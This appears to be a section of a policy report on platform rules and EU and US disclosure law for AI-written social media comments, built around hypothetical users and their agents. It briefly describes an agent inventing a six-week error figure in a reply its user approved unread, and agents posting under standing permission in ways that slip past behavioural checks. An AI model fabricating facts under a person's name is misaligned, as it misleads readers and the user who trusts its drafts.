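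In May 2026 LinkedIn announced new classifiers to detect posts that seem to be AI-generated and lack a clear perspective, and comments that automation tools produce in bulk with little or no human input. Human editors labelled thousands of posts as generic or original to train the system. For comments, LinkedIn also looks at how quickly and how often an account posts. It often shows posts it considers slop only to the author's direct contacts, but doesn't delete them.

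Social Media Today reports that Laura Lorenzetti, LinkedIn's executive editor, said "It's ok to use AI to help you write" as long as posts and comments represent the person's own voice and perspective. That clearly permits Helen's edited draft. It could also permit the wording of her approved draft if she agrees with it, but the ban on commenting tools still applies if an outside agent submits the draft.

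A quality rule can easily miss the invented detail in Helen's approved draft, "We tried this in 2023. Errors went up for the first six weeks." The agent took the trial from her email but made up the six weeks. Because the draft sounds like original expertise, a classifier that looks for generic writing is unlikely to flag it. The same classifier may well demote "Congratulations, Tom, well deserved", even if Helen typed it herself and meant it. An agent with access to someone's private messages can add the kind of detail that LinkedIn rewards, whether or not that person has read the result.

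LinkedIn also has a problem with people coordinating their comments. Social Media Today describes "engagement pods", groups whose members agree to like and comment on each other's posts so that more people see them. A rule against automation would not apply to a pod whose members write all their comments themselves.

### LinkedIn's figures

LinkedIn said in May that its system correctly identified generic content 94 per cent of the time in early tests. The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* points out that the company released no data that outsiders could check and that nobody knows how often the system wrongly flags legitimate posts. It is also unclear what the 94 per cent measures. If it is the share of generic posts that the system caught, it doesn't include original posts flagged by mistake. If it is the share of all posts classified correctly, a system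 that never flagged anything would also score 94 per cent on a feed where 6 per cent of posts were generic. Either way, the test measures whether the system agrees with LinkedIn's editors about what is generic, not whether AI wrote it.

On 30 July LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button to the menu on each post, with a version for comments to follow, according to SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026). LinkedIn uses the reports to help train its models. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that more than a million people clicked the button in the first two weeks, and that LinkedIn said members were seeing 40 per cent less of what it classified as AI slop than a few weeks earlier.

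A million clicks show that many people dislike what they see, but the experiments described earlier suggest that people often can't identify AI text correctly. If LinkedIn trains its models on these reports without checking them, the models may learn which posts annoy people or merely look like AI, rather than which ones AI wrote.

In November LinkedIn introduced classifiers that rank suspected AI comments lower under the default "most relevant" setting, and it changed its notifications so that authors hear mainly about "high-quality" comments. Chief product officer Hari Srinivasan said views of slop comments had already fallen by more than 20 per cent in testing (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*). LinkedIn planned to extend the change to everyone soon.

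Even if the test result holds for all users, most views of slop comments would remain. The total reduction could also be smaller than 20 per cent, because LinkedIn presumably counts only the slop its classifier recognises. Suppose AI slop comments get 1,000 views a day and the classifier recognises the comments behind 600 of them. Cutting those 600 views by 20 per cent would remove 120, or 12 per cent of the total. The August figure has the same weakness. It also compares two points a few weeks apart, so some of the drop could have come from people posting less slop or from changes to the classifier. Users may not notice much difference. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* asks in the rest of its headline why the writer's feed is still full of it.

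### Reddit, Meta and YouTube

Labelling rules on the largest platforms mostly concern realistic media. In Gao and colleagues' survey, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube required people to disclose AI content mainly where viewers might mistake it for something real. YouTube exempted AI that only helps with production. Facebook and Instagram did not require users to label AI images, but added a label if their systems detected AI. These platforms often recognise AI images by metadata that the image generator attaches. Text replies are not realistic media and carry no such metadata, so these rules do almost nothing about AI comments.

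Meta applies its general content standards to AI text and also acts against automation. When it objected to CommSlayer's automatic replies, it in effect required approval of each reply, although its labelling policy has no such requirement.

Reddit, too, applied its ordinary rules to AI content, and it required labels on political advertisements containing it. A lorry drivers' association would therefore have to label an AI-generated political advertisement there, but the labelling rule would not cover a thousand supporters who posted AI-written comments with the same message. Reddit communities can also set their own rules on AI, so whether Helen may post her edited draft can depend on which community Tom used.

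### Sites that restrict AI writing itself

The strictest rules come from sites where people go for other people's personal knowledge. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, banned AI-generated and AI-assisted text everywhere except in user profiles. It argued that anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere. Readers could report suspected AI answers as plagiarism. Yelp threatened to remove AI-written reviews and close repeat offenders' accounts.

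Stack Overflow's argument applies well to general knowledge but less well to Helen's reply. Tom could learn about four-day weeks from a chatbot, but not about what happened in her warehouse. The stronger reason for banning AI from reviews and personal accounts is that readers rely on the writer having experienced what they describe. Yelp's ban protects those readers, but it also excludes a customer who describes a bad meal truthfully and needs AI to help with her English.

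Medium required writers to disclose AI text but exempted the use of AI for grammar checks, outlining and fact-checking. Fully AI-generated articles could stay on the site, but Medium would not recommend them to a wider audience. The policy is a reasonable compromise for long articles but would be clumsy for short comments, where a disclosure might be as long as the text.

### What AI companies can stop

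The companies that supply the AI can also refuse customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2024) describes accounts that used its models through an Israeli start-up to run fake personas on X. The models wrote the personas' biographies, analysed other people's posts and drafted replies. The operation sent users links to gambling sites, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

Like the gambling operation, Helen's agent analyses posts and drafts replies, and OpenAI now sells agents that can do this for ordinary subscribers. The operation was objectionable for its false identities, spam and scale. None of these applies to a real person who approves one reply to a former colleague, so the case is not a precedent against AI ghostwriting in general.

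Unlike a platform, the company that runs Helen's agent can record whether she opened the draft, how long she looked at it and when she pressed the button. It could also refuse to post any comment she hadn't approved. But most of the agents described earlier let users choose how much to approve, and a spammer can switch to a model that no company supervises.

### Wrongly flagged people

A mistaken suspension is at least obvious to the person affected. During the July removals, one X user reported receiving a spam notice, asking for a review and getting the account back about 12 hours later. One recovery is weak evidence about the error rate, since people who failed to recover their accounts could no longer use them to complain on X.

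Reducing visibility does less damage when the platform is wrong, but the people affected may never find out. Helen might notice only that fewer people answer her comments, which could have many other causes. LinkedIn has said that its new tools will let people know when a post sounds "inauthentic" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). A warning would help, particularly if people could contest it. Gao and colleagues found that 13 platforms applied AI labels automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their work was wrongly labelled.

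In July, Substack introduced a feature based on Pangram's detector that lets users scan a post or comment for an estimate of how much AI contributed. Readers can now check for undisclosed AI use themselves and accuse the writer of it, though the limits of detectors described earlier still apply.

### Approval that a platform cannot see

Platforms that want a person to approve AI-written comments have to guess from an account's behaviour whether that happened. If Helen saves up thirty drafts and approves them during one lunch break, the comments all arrive within minutes and her account looks like a bot. If she gives the agent standing permission to post without her review and it spreads the same thirty over a week, her account looks like an active professional's. A limit on speed or volume would therefore catch only the comments she had approved.

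The agent's company could send the platform a record of each approval, but the record would not prove that anyone read the text before approving it. Dishonest operators could also forge the record.

Smaller platforms may lack the resources even for behavioural checks. Digg, a relaunched link-sharing site, closed its app and laid off staff in March 2026 after AI agents and automated accounts arrived within hours of its test launch. Its chief executive said the company needed time to deal with out-of-control spam. X can assign much of its product team to the problem, but a local forum with two volunteer moderators may have to choose between requiring proof of identity and tolerating a lot of bots.

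### Platforms that sell writing tools

Many platforms that restrict AI content also help people produce it. Gao and colleagues found that 17 of the 40 platforms offered their own AI tools. LinkedIn put a "Rewrite with AI" prompt in the box where people write posts, and added AI help to profiles and job applications. In May, around the time LinkedIn announced its new classifiers, its owner Microsoft demonstrated a new AI writing feature with a LinkedIn post that The Decoder called "maximally generic".

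LinkedIn's rewriting button is consistent with its rules, which permit help with writing but oppose automated posting. However, someone could use the button, get bland text and then lose readers because the text was classified as bland. LinkedIn seems to have recognised this problem, because in July it announced that it would replace its "enhance your post" tool with one that proofreads without changing the writer's voice.

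Commercial interests can also influence who gets an exemption. X's limit on replies doesn't apply to Enterprise customers. Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in July 2026, but exempted videos that people edit or enhance with its own AI tools. Meta has a similar conflict of interest now that it offers its own agent, Muse. A rule against software that mimics human activity would be much more credible if Meta also applied it to comments that Muse posts under users' names.

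## Disclosure duties in European Union law

Each platform sets its own rules on AI comments and can change them at any time. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has added duties that apply whichever platform a comment appears on. Some fall on the provider, the company that supplies an AI system, and one falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A social network that only carries other people's AI comments has no duty under Article 50.

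The article is short, so most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Three of the article's duties matter for public comments.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Main limits |
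|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people dealing with it directly learn that it is AI | The AI is obvious, or a person properly reviews and sends the text |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Standard editing and other minor changes |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Human review with editorial responsibility, or purely personal use |

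### Agents that reply to people

Article 50(1) applies when an AI system interacts directly with people and can respond to them. One message and one reply are enough, even if the AI starts the exchange. The Commission's examples include AI bots on social networks, so the article almost certainly covers an agent that replies to strangers under a standing permission.

Under paragraph 31 of the Guidelines, an agent has to disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often can't know in advance whom an agent will contact, so they should build and instruct it to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. If Helen's agent posted under a standing permission, its reply to Tom would need to begin with something like "I'm an AI agent replying for Helen Marsh".

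The duty to name Helen has weaker legal support than the duty to mention AI. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission adds a duty to identify the principal, reasoning that people need to know who delegated the task and who is accountable for it. A court might agree, but it could also hold that the article doesn't require this.

Each person must receive the notice by their first interaction with the agent. A line in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The Commission thinks one prominent notice per person will usually be enough, though the agent must also say that it is an AI if someone asks or seems confused.

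This works well in a private chat but less well in a public thread, where new people keep joining. Someone who answers the agent's tenth reply may not have seen the notice on the first, and a label on the account's profile is easy to miss. The Guidelines don't discuss threads, so the safest course for a provider is to put the notice on every reply.

No notice is necessary if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience. A reply under Helen's name and photograph can't qualify. Tom may know that such agents exist, but the Commission says that general awareness of them doesn't mean people recognise one when they encounter it.

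### Replies that a person reviews and sends

The duty in Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction with an AI system. If a customer service worker uses AI to help write an answer and then sends it, the customer is interacting with the worker. Helen also posts her edited draft herself, so Article 50(1) doesn't require a notice.

Disclosure is harder to settle when the user approves the agent's draft. Under paragraph 30, providers should not use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure, but outputs "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors" are exempt. An agent therefore still needs to disclose itself if its user only had the chance to read the reply, but may not need to if the user reviewed it properly.

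The paragraph doesn't define proper review, but Helen would probably fail any reasonable test because she read only the first line of the reply to Tom. Whether she "sent" the reply is also debatable, because she pressed a button and the agent submitted the text. That seems a minor difficulty, since software also transmits ordinary email. It is more doubtful that she was the main interlocutor, because the agent found Tom's post, wrote the reply and was ready to draft the next one.

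Providers have to design the agent before they know how carefully Helen will read its drafts. A cautious provider could add the notice by default and let her remove it only after opening the full text. But the Guidelines don't explain whether the provider would be in breach if she opened the text without reviewing it. Article 50(1) puts no duty on Helen, so any case against her for deleting the notice would have to rest on Article 50(4).

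### Marks that only software can read

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that this grace period has ended. The grace period never applied to the duty in Article 50(1).

The marking duty excludes standard editing, such as correcting grammar or slightly polishing style, but covers rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. If Helen dictates her opinion and a chatbot only corrects the grammar, the text needs no mark, but it presumably needs one if the chatbot expands her one-line note into a paragraph.

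Plain text can't carry attached data as an image file can, so providers have to put the mark in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes one method. A language model often has several equally good next words and picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine that pick. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit it and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved.

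The estimate is poor for short passages, which contain few such choices. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which companies can adopt voluntarily to show they comply with the Act, therefore exempts very short text. It requires watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, which is roughly 150 words according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Helen's 24-word reply is far below the threshold, as most comments probably are, so the rule will do much more to identify long AI-written posts than AI-written replies.

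Ordinary readers may not be able to check for the mark. As long as text watermarks remain unreliable, the Code lets companies restrict the checking tool to verified experts, such as researchers, fact-checkers and authorities. Anthropic's key detects only Claude's watermark, so a negative result doesn't rule out another company's AI. A positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it doesn't identify the user. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that the policy is narrower than news coverage suggested.

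Watermarks can also cast suspicion on people who wrote their own comments. The Commission lists AI translation among the minor changes that need no mark, but Anthropic watermarks translations because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes a comment in Polish and has Claude translate it into English could publish text with an AI watermark, even though all the ideas and arguments in it are hers.

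### Text on matters of public interest

Of the three duties, only the one in Article 50(4) can apply to the person whose name is on a comment. It requires deployers to label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Paragraph 131 of the Guidelines interprets each part of that phrase broadly. Text is published if a fairly large, indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, so posting in a small private chat group doesn't count. Informing the public includes communicating opinions as well as facts. Public interest covers politics, public services, health, the environment and any economic or cultural development that may be publicly debated.

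A comment arguing for or against a tax could easily meet all these conditions. The Commission excludes short texts that don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so a message like "Congratulations, Tom" would not meet them.

The duty doesn't apply to people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity". Under paragraph 19, an activity is professional if the person regularly gains an economic benefit from it or otherwise acts in a business, trade, occupational or freelance capacity. The examples of personal use include students who have AI write their homework and people who spread deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity, so a large audience evidently doesn't make an activity professional. Under paragraph 20, the exclusion covers only the user's duties, so the provider still has to make its agent disclose that it is AI and to mark its output.

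Helen's reply shows how hard it can be to classify someone's activity. She lives in Leeds, outside the EU, but the Act covers deployers there if they foresee that people in the EU will use the AI's output. If Tom's company is in Rotterdam, she presumably foresees this. Nobody pays her to comment, but she set up the agent to stay visible among people in logistics, which seems to be an occupational purpose. The four-day week is also a subject of public debate. Her reply might therefore need a label, unless she reviewed the text properly.

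The Guidelines give no example of an employee posting about her own industry on her own initiative. This is a serious omission because such posts are common on LinkedIn and many are written by AI. The position is clearer if her employer tells her to post, because the employer, rather than the employee, is then the deployer.

### What counts as human review

AI text on a matter of public interest needs no label if two conditions are met: it has undergone human review or editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under paragraphs 133 to 138 of the Guidelines, these conditions require much more than clicking the approval button in a typical agent.

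The Commission defines human review as deliberate examination of the substance, including at least a check of the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that power. The Commission does not accept spell-checking, the mere existence of an editorial policy, or "cursory editorial approval" by someone who does not engage with the substance.

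Automated reviewers such as Meta's Sentinel and xAI's Auto Review may block dangerous actions, but their approval can't replace a person's under this exception.

Under this standard, Helen would have had to check the six-week figure. Looking up her old email would have taken a minute or two and shown that the figure was made up. Reading the whole draft carefully might not have been enough, because the figure sounds plausible.

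The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. If Helen approves a paragraph and the agent then rewrites it to sound friendlier, the new version counts as unreviewed AI text. Correcting a spelling mistake presumably doesn't void the exception.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and an individual can hold it. The identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation must be public and easy to find. An anonymous account would probably not meet this requirement. A named account on a professional network may meet it, though the Guidelines don't discuss whether a profile with a message button counts as contact details.

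The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also says that reviewed text "does not need to be labelled". Review alone is still not enough, because the article joins review and editorial responsibility with "and", and its wording prevails over a summary.

### A citizen's agent that posts unattended

Anna Nowak is a retired teacher in Kraków who supports a planned tram line. Her agent has standing permission to reply to posts about the line and publishes twenty replies a week that she never sees.

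The replies express opinions on a public matter and nobody reviews them, so a professional deployer would have to label them. Anna doesn't have to, because she is acting privately and earns nothing. But the agent's provider must still make the agent tell people who interact with it that it is AI and, according to the Guidelines, that it is acting for her.

If Anna instructs the agent never to mention AI, the provider is still responsible for the agent's design. Letting users turn off disclosure so easily would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that providers must ensure people are "effectively and consistently informed". But if Anna copies the agent's text and posts it herself, she is the one communicating with readers, and the provider's duty under Article 50(1) probably no longer applies.

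The answer is less certain if Anna is the unpaid chair of a residents' group. Her work is not professional, but it may not be "purely personal" either, and the Commission requires both for the exemption. None of the Commission's examples involves volunteers or political activists. If the group is a legal entity and the agent posts on its behalf, the group is probably the deployer and would have to label the replies.

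### A consultant who approves each draft

Rui Costa is a freelancer who advises companies in Lisbon on energy policy. To attract clients, he uses an AI agent that finds posts about electricity charges and drafts replies under his name. He approves the replies before they appear.

The personal exclusion does not cover him because freelance work is professional. His replies give opinions on public policy to anyone who reads the thread, so they need a label unless he meets the conditions for the review exception. He has the expertise the Commission asks for and can take responsibility under his own name, but he still has to use that expertise on each draft. If he reads a reply, checks its figures against the regulator's website and corrects a mistake, he can publish it unlabelled.

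If he goes through thirty drafts in a 45-minute lunch break, he has an average of 90 seconds for each. That may be enough to judge a two-sentence opinion on a subject he knows well, but not to verify an unfamiliar statistic. The Guidelines set no minimum time, so whether 90 seconds is enough depends on what each draft contains. The legal test assumes that people can review long queues of drafts properly, but whether they can is a separate question.

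The agent's provider also has to consider whether Rui is the main interlocutor under Article 50(1). He probably is if he reviews the replies carefully, but the Guidelines define review only for Article 50(4). A court might apply the same standard to both duties, or it might accept a lighter check under Article 50(1) because the Commission's example there is a customer service worker who uses an AI writing aid. Under the stricter standard, Rui's hurried approvals would not count as review, so he would have to label the replies and the provider would have to make the agent disclose that it is an AI.

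### A supporter who sends a campaign letter

Suppose the lorry-parking campaign takes place in Ireland. The trade association's AI writes a different letter for each supporter, and Aoife Byrne, a driver, signs hers and sends it to the transport regulator.

The association seems to be the deployer because it decided to use AI and how. It can't claim personal use because only individuals can. Whether Aoife is also a deployer depends on her role. If she only signs, she has no authority over the AI. If she types her own story into the association's tool and asks for changes, she is using it more actively. But the Commission attributes use "on behalf or under the authority" of a professional deployer to that deployer, so the deployer may still be the association.

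It is even less clear whether Article 50(4) covers the letter. A letter to one regulator is correspondence meant to persuade officials. Many agencies later post such letters online, but it is uncertain whether this makes them text published "with the purpose of informing the public". The regulator doesn't become a deployer by posting the letter, because it had no control over the AI. If the association publishes the letters on its own website as testimony from drivers, the case for a label is much stronger.

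The association might then rely on the review exception. But if its policy officer carefully checks a master letter and the AI then rewords it a thousand times, the Commission's rule on later changes would probably void the exception for every version. Aoife's reading of her own version might restore the exception for that letter. She knows about lorry parking, but "professional judgement" is an odd requirement for a citizen writing to a regulator, and it is unclear whether she or the association holds editorial responsibility.

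Even a correct label might not reveal who organised the campaign, because Article 50(4) doesn't require the label to name the association. A label also doesn't make a forged letter lawful. If a consultant files one in Aoife's name without her consent, other laws, such as those on data protection and fraud, still apply.

### What the Code of Practice asks of deployers

The Code of Practice gives more practical instructions to deployers that sign it. Their label must prominently show the letters "AI" and be noticeable without a click. For text, the label can go at the top or near the headline. For single words or brief phrases, a notice beside the text or at the start of a session can be enough.

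The EU offers free icons reading "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED". In user tests, icons with explicit wording were significantly clearer than those without. Tom cannot tell from either icon whether Helen read the reply, but the Code encourages signatories to add a second layer explaining how they used AI.

Deployers that rely on the review exception need a written policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures that make review adequate. Signatories must also publish contact details and add missing labels when someone reports them with good reason. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial standards.

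Those who rely on the exception don't have to document each review. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg nevertheless describes the exception as requiring "genuine, documented" review, which is sensible advice for a company that may have to defend a particular post. A policy shows that the company planned to check its texts, but an investigator would want to know what someone did to review a particular comment. The agent's log of a person's approval would be better evidence of that, despite its limits.

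Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Commission lists 95 signatories to the part for providers and 192 to the part for deployers. OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have signed the providers' part, but xAI isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and may get more requests for information. The providers' part concerns marking and detection, so signing it doesn't show that a company's agents disclose that they are AI.

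### Penalties and enforcement

Breaching Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. If an authority treats Rui as a small business and he earns €60,000 a year, his maximum fine would be €1,800. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional.

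National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, which generally includes the leading companies' agents. A complaint about Rui's missing label would therefore go to a national authority, while a complaint about an agent that does not disclose that it is an AI might go to the AI Office.

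National authorities are still getting started. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Poland's AI office began work on 28 October and was the first fully established national AI enforcement body in the EU. If so, Article 50 had applied for almost three months before any member state had a fully established enforcement body. The Polish office can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches, stop the use of a system and impose fines. The report adds that common technical standards for marking are still unfinished.

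### Do the exceptions make sense?

General criticism of Article 50 has focused on how much disclosure can achieve. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't deal with the wider threats to European democracies on their own. The exceptions for reviewed text and personal use have more specific weaknesses.

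The review exception fits poorly with the label's stated purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label should tell people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. When an editor fact-checks an AI-written article, the article becomes more trustworthy, but its origin does not change, and readers may still think a journalist wrote it.

The exception is easier to defend as a way to encourage checking. If a newspaper had to put the same label on a summary it had verified as a content farm puts on unread text, it would have less reason to verify its summaries. Newspaper readers also rely largely on the institution, which can correct errors and answer for them. This defence is weaker for a personal reply, because Tom would still be wrong to think Helen wrote it even if she had checked every word.

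The exception is also hard to police, because the text doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it. Dishonest deployers can claim to have reviewed everything, at least until an authority investigates.

The personal-use exclusion depends on why someone posts, not how many people read it. A private citizen with 300,000 followers can publish unlabelled AI opinions about an election, while Rui must label an unreviewed reply that forty people see. But a duty based on reach would need a threshold, and a duty on everyone would place a heavy burden on ordinary political speech, because millions of people would have to decide whether each comment concerns a matter of public interest and could be fined for getting it wrong. Providers' notices identifying an agent as an AI already cover agents that post unattended, but they don't cover a private citizen who has a chatbot write a political comment and pastes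 it in herself. Nobody has to tell her readers that AI wrote it, and if it is shorter than about 150 words, it may not carry a watermark either.

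## Disclosure law and proposals in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 50. Some states require certain bots or chatbots to identify themselves, and older laws on fraud, advertising and impersonation apply whether or not anyone used AI. The disclosure laws are narrow partly because the First Amendment limits what a government can make people say in their own comments. California has a closely related bot law, and its legislature recently considered a much broader one.

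### California's bot law

California passed SB 1001 in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. Its definition of a bot, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers an automated online account if all or substantially all of its posts or other actions are "not the result of a person".

According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, using a bot account is unlawful only if the user intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message. The user must also aim to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

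Suppose Tom has moved to Oakland, and Helen's agent replies to him under a standing permission. Helen isn't selling anything and the four-day week isn't on a ballot, so the law doesn't apply, even though Tom thinks he is talking to her. If she sold scheduling software and the agent recommended it, the reply would be commercial. But a prosecutor would have to show that she meant to deceive Tom about what the message said, which is hard if every claim about the software is true. The account must also be almost wholly automated, so it probably isn't a bot if Helen types a third of her comments herself.

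SB 1001's limit to elections excludes most campaigns aimed at officials, such as an effort to sway seven county commissioners' vote on a pipeline resolution. The law also has no penalty or enforcement provision of its own, so prosecutors would have to rely on general laws, such as California's ban on unlawful business practices.

### What AB 410 would have changed

Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025. Her first version removed the conditions about intent, sales and elections. The amended version, which AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) reproduces, kept the old prohibition and added a separate duty without those conditions. Anyone using a bot "to autonomously communicate" would have had to ensure it identified itself at first contact, answered truthfully when asked whether it was human, and didn't otherwise mislead people about whether it was human. Public prosecutors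 could have sought $1,000 per violation.

The amended AB 410 would also have changed the definition of a bot. The definition in SB 1001 depends on whether a person caused the posts. AB 410 would instead have covered an automated account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human, if substantially all of its posts or actions were "the outputs of generative artificial intelligence".

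Suppose Helen opens a new account where her agent writes everything and she approves each post. The account is arguably not a bot under SB 1001, because her choice to publish each post makes it the result of a person. But the account could be a bot under AB 410, because all the words are AI output. Neither text defines "automated", and a court might decide that an account isn't automated if nothing appears without its owner's approval.

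Even if Helen's account met the new definition, she probably wouldn't have had to disclose anything. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*, a legislative analysis, explains that Wilson agreed to exempt bots with "some form of human oversight". It compares this exemption to a California law under which AI-written messages to patients need no disclaimer if a licensed health worker reads or reviews them. The bill didn't define oversight or require anyone to read the bot's output, so Helen's glance at the first line might have been enough.

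The table assumes that each account posts only in the way described.

| How the account works | Bot under SB 1001? | Bot under amended AB 410? | New duty to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen revises AI drafts of her own points | No | Possibly | No |
| Helen approves every AI draft | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| The agent posts under standing permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software repeats a slogan that a person wrote | Yes | No | No |

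The last row looks like a drafting mistake. An earlier version covered accounts whose posts were not the result of a human or were the result of generative AI. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected that listing these separately implied that an AI might count as a person. The final wording removed the overlap by deleting the older half of the definition, which covered posts that were not the result of a human. That would have taken simple, scripted bots out of the law.

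The new definition would also have applied to the old prohibition, which doesn't contain the word "autonomously". If Helen had approved AI-written posts to sway an election, and meant to deceive readers about both their origin and content, her approval might not have protected her.

AB 410 never became law. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) records that the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 and a Senate committee by 13 to 0. The Senate's appropriations committee then held it back on 29 August 2025, and no later action followed. The legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so the bill died. The public record doesn't explain why the committee stopped it. Microsoft supported the bill, Oakland Privacy had dropped its opposition in April 2025, and the committee's analysis mentioned only unknown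 but potentially significant court costs.

### The AI Transparency Act leaves out text

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that providers must put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer the public a free detection tool. State authorities can seek penalties, but individuals can't sue.

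The Act defines generative AI to include systems that write text, but the duties that took effect in August apply only to images, video and audio, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes. According to LexBlog, the word "text" was removed from the substantive provisions before the law passed. A company whose chatbot writes comments and makes pictures therefore had to mark only the pictures.

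Another law, SB 1000, amended the Act on 30 September and took effect immediately. The Act had covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 removed this threshold. The change extends the Act to many smaller companies but doesn't by itself extend it to text.

### Laws for customers and chatbot users

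Most other state disclosure laws protect people who deal with a business or use a chatbot themselves. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) describes AB 1609, a California law signed on 28 September that requires companies to disclose when a customer service representative is a chatbot. Maine adopted a broader commercial rule in 2025 that bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they tell the consumer it is not. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a consumer clearly asks.

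California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, operators must give notice if a reasonable person could think the chatbot was human. A newer law, SB 1119, adds protections for minors. WilmerHale notes that it allows a child who suffers actual harm to sue, or a parent to sue on the child's behalf. Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026) describes a labeling rule for ads in which AI-generated people replace actors.

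None of these laws seems to cover Helen's reply, since Tom is neither her customer nor a user of her agent. A freelancer whose agent answers potential clients in Maine might have to disclose that an agent is replying, because the conversation is commercial.

### AI-written submissions to public agencies

California's SB 1159 directly addresses AI-written comments to government. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) includes the bill's text and states that most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so as of December SB 1159 is probably not yet in force.

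The law forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a natural person submitted information to a government agency or otherwise dealt with one. This covers a consultant who has AI write a comment in Helen's name without her consent, and seems to cover comments from invented people. It probably doesn't cover a consultant who puts a thousand stolen names on a letter he wrote himself, because he used no AI. The word "knowingly" may also protect an organiser who relied on a vague opt-in like the one in North Carolina and believed the supporters had agreed. The section contains no penalty.

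SB 1159 also specifies that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under California's laws on public records, open meetings, rule-making and environmental review. In its analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that no agency treated AI systems as people anyway, so the effect is unclear. The committee added a protection that lets individuals use AI or autonomous agents for their own dealings with an agency if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

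This condition limits how much a person submits, whether or not she has read it. If Anna Nowak lived in Sacramento and her agent filed one comment a month about a tram line, she would apparently be within the limit even if she never saw the comments. An agent that commented on every agenda item of every city council in California would exceed it. The law doesn't specify what happens then, though an agency might argue that it can ignore comments that no "person" made. Campaign letters would easily pass, because each of a thousand supporters sends only one. SB 1159 also doesn't require anyone to disclose who organised them.

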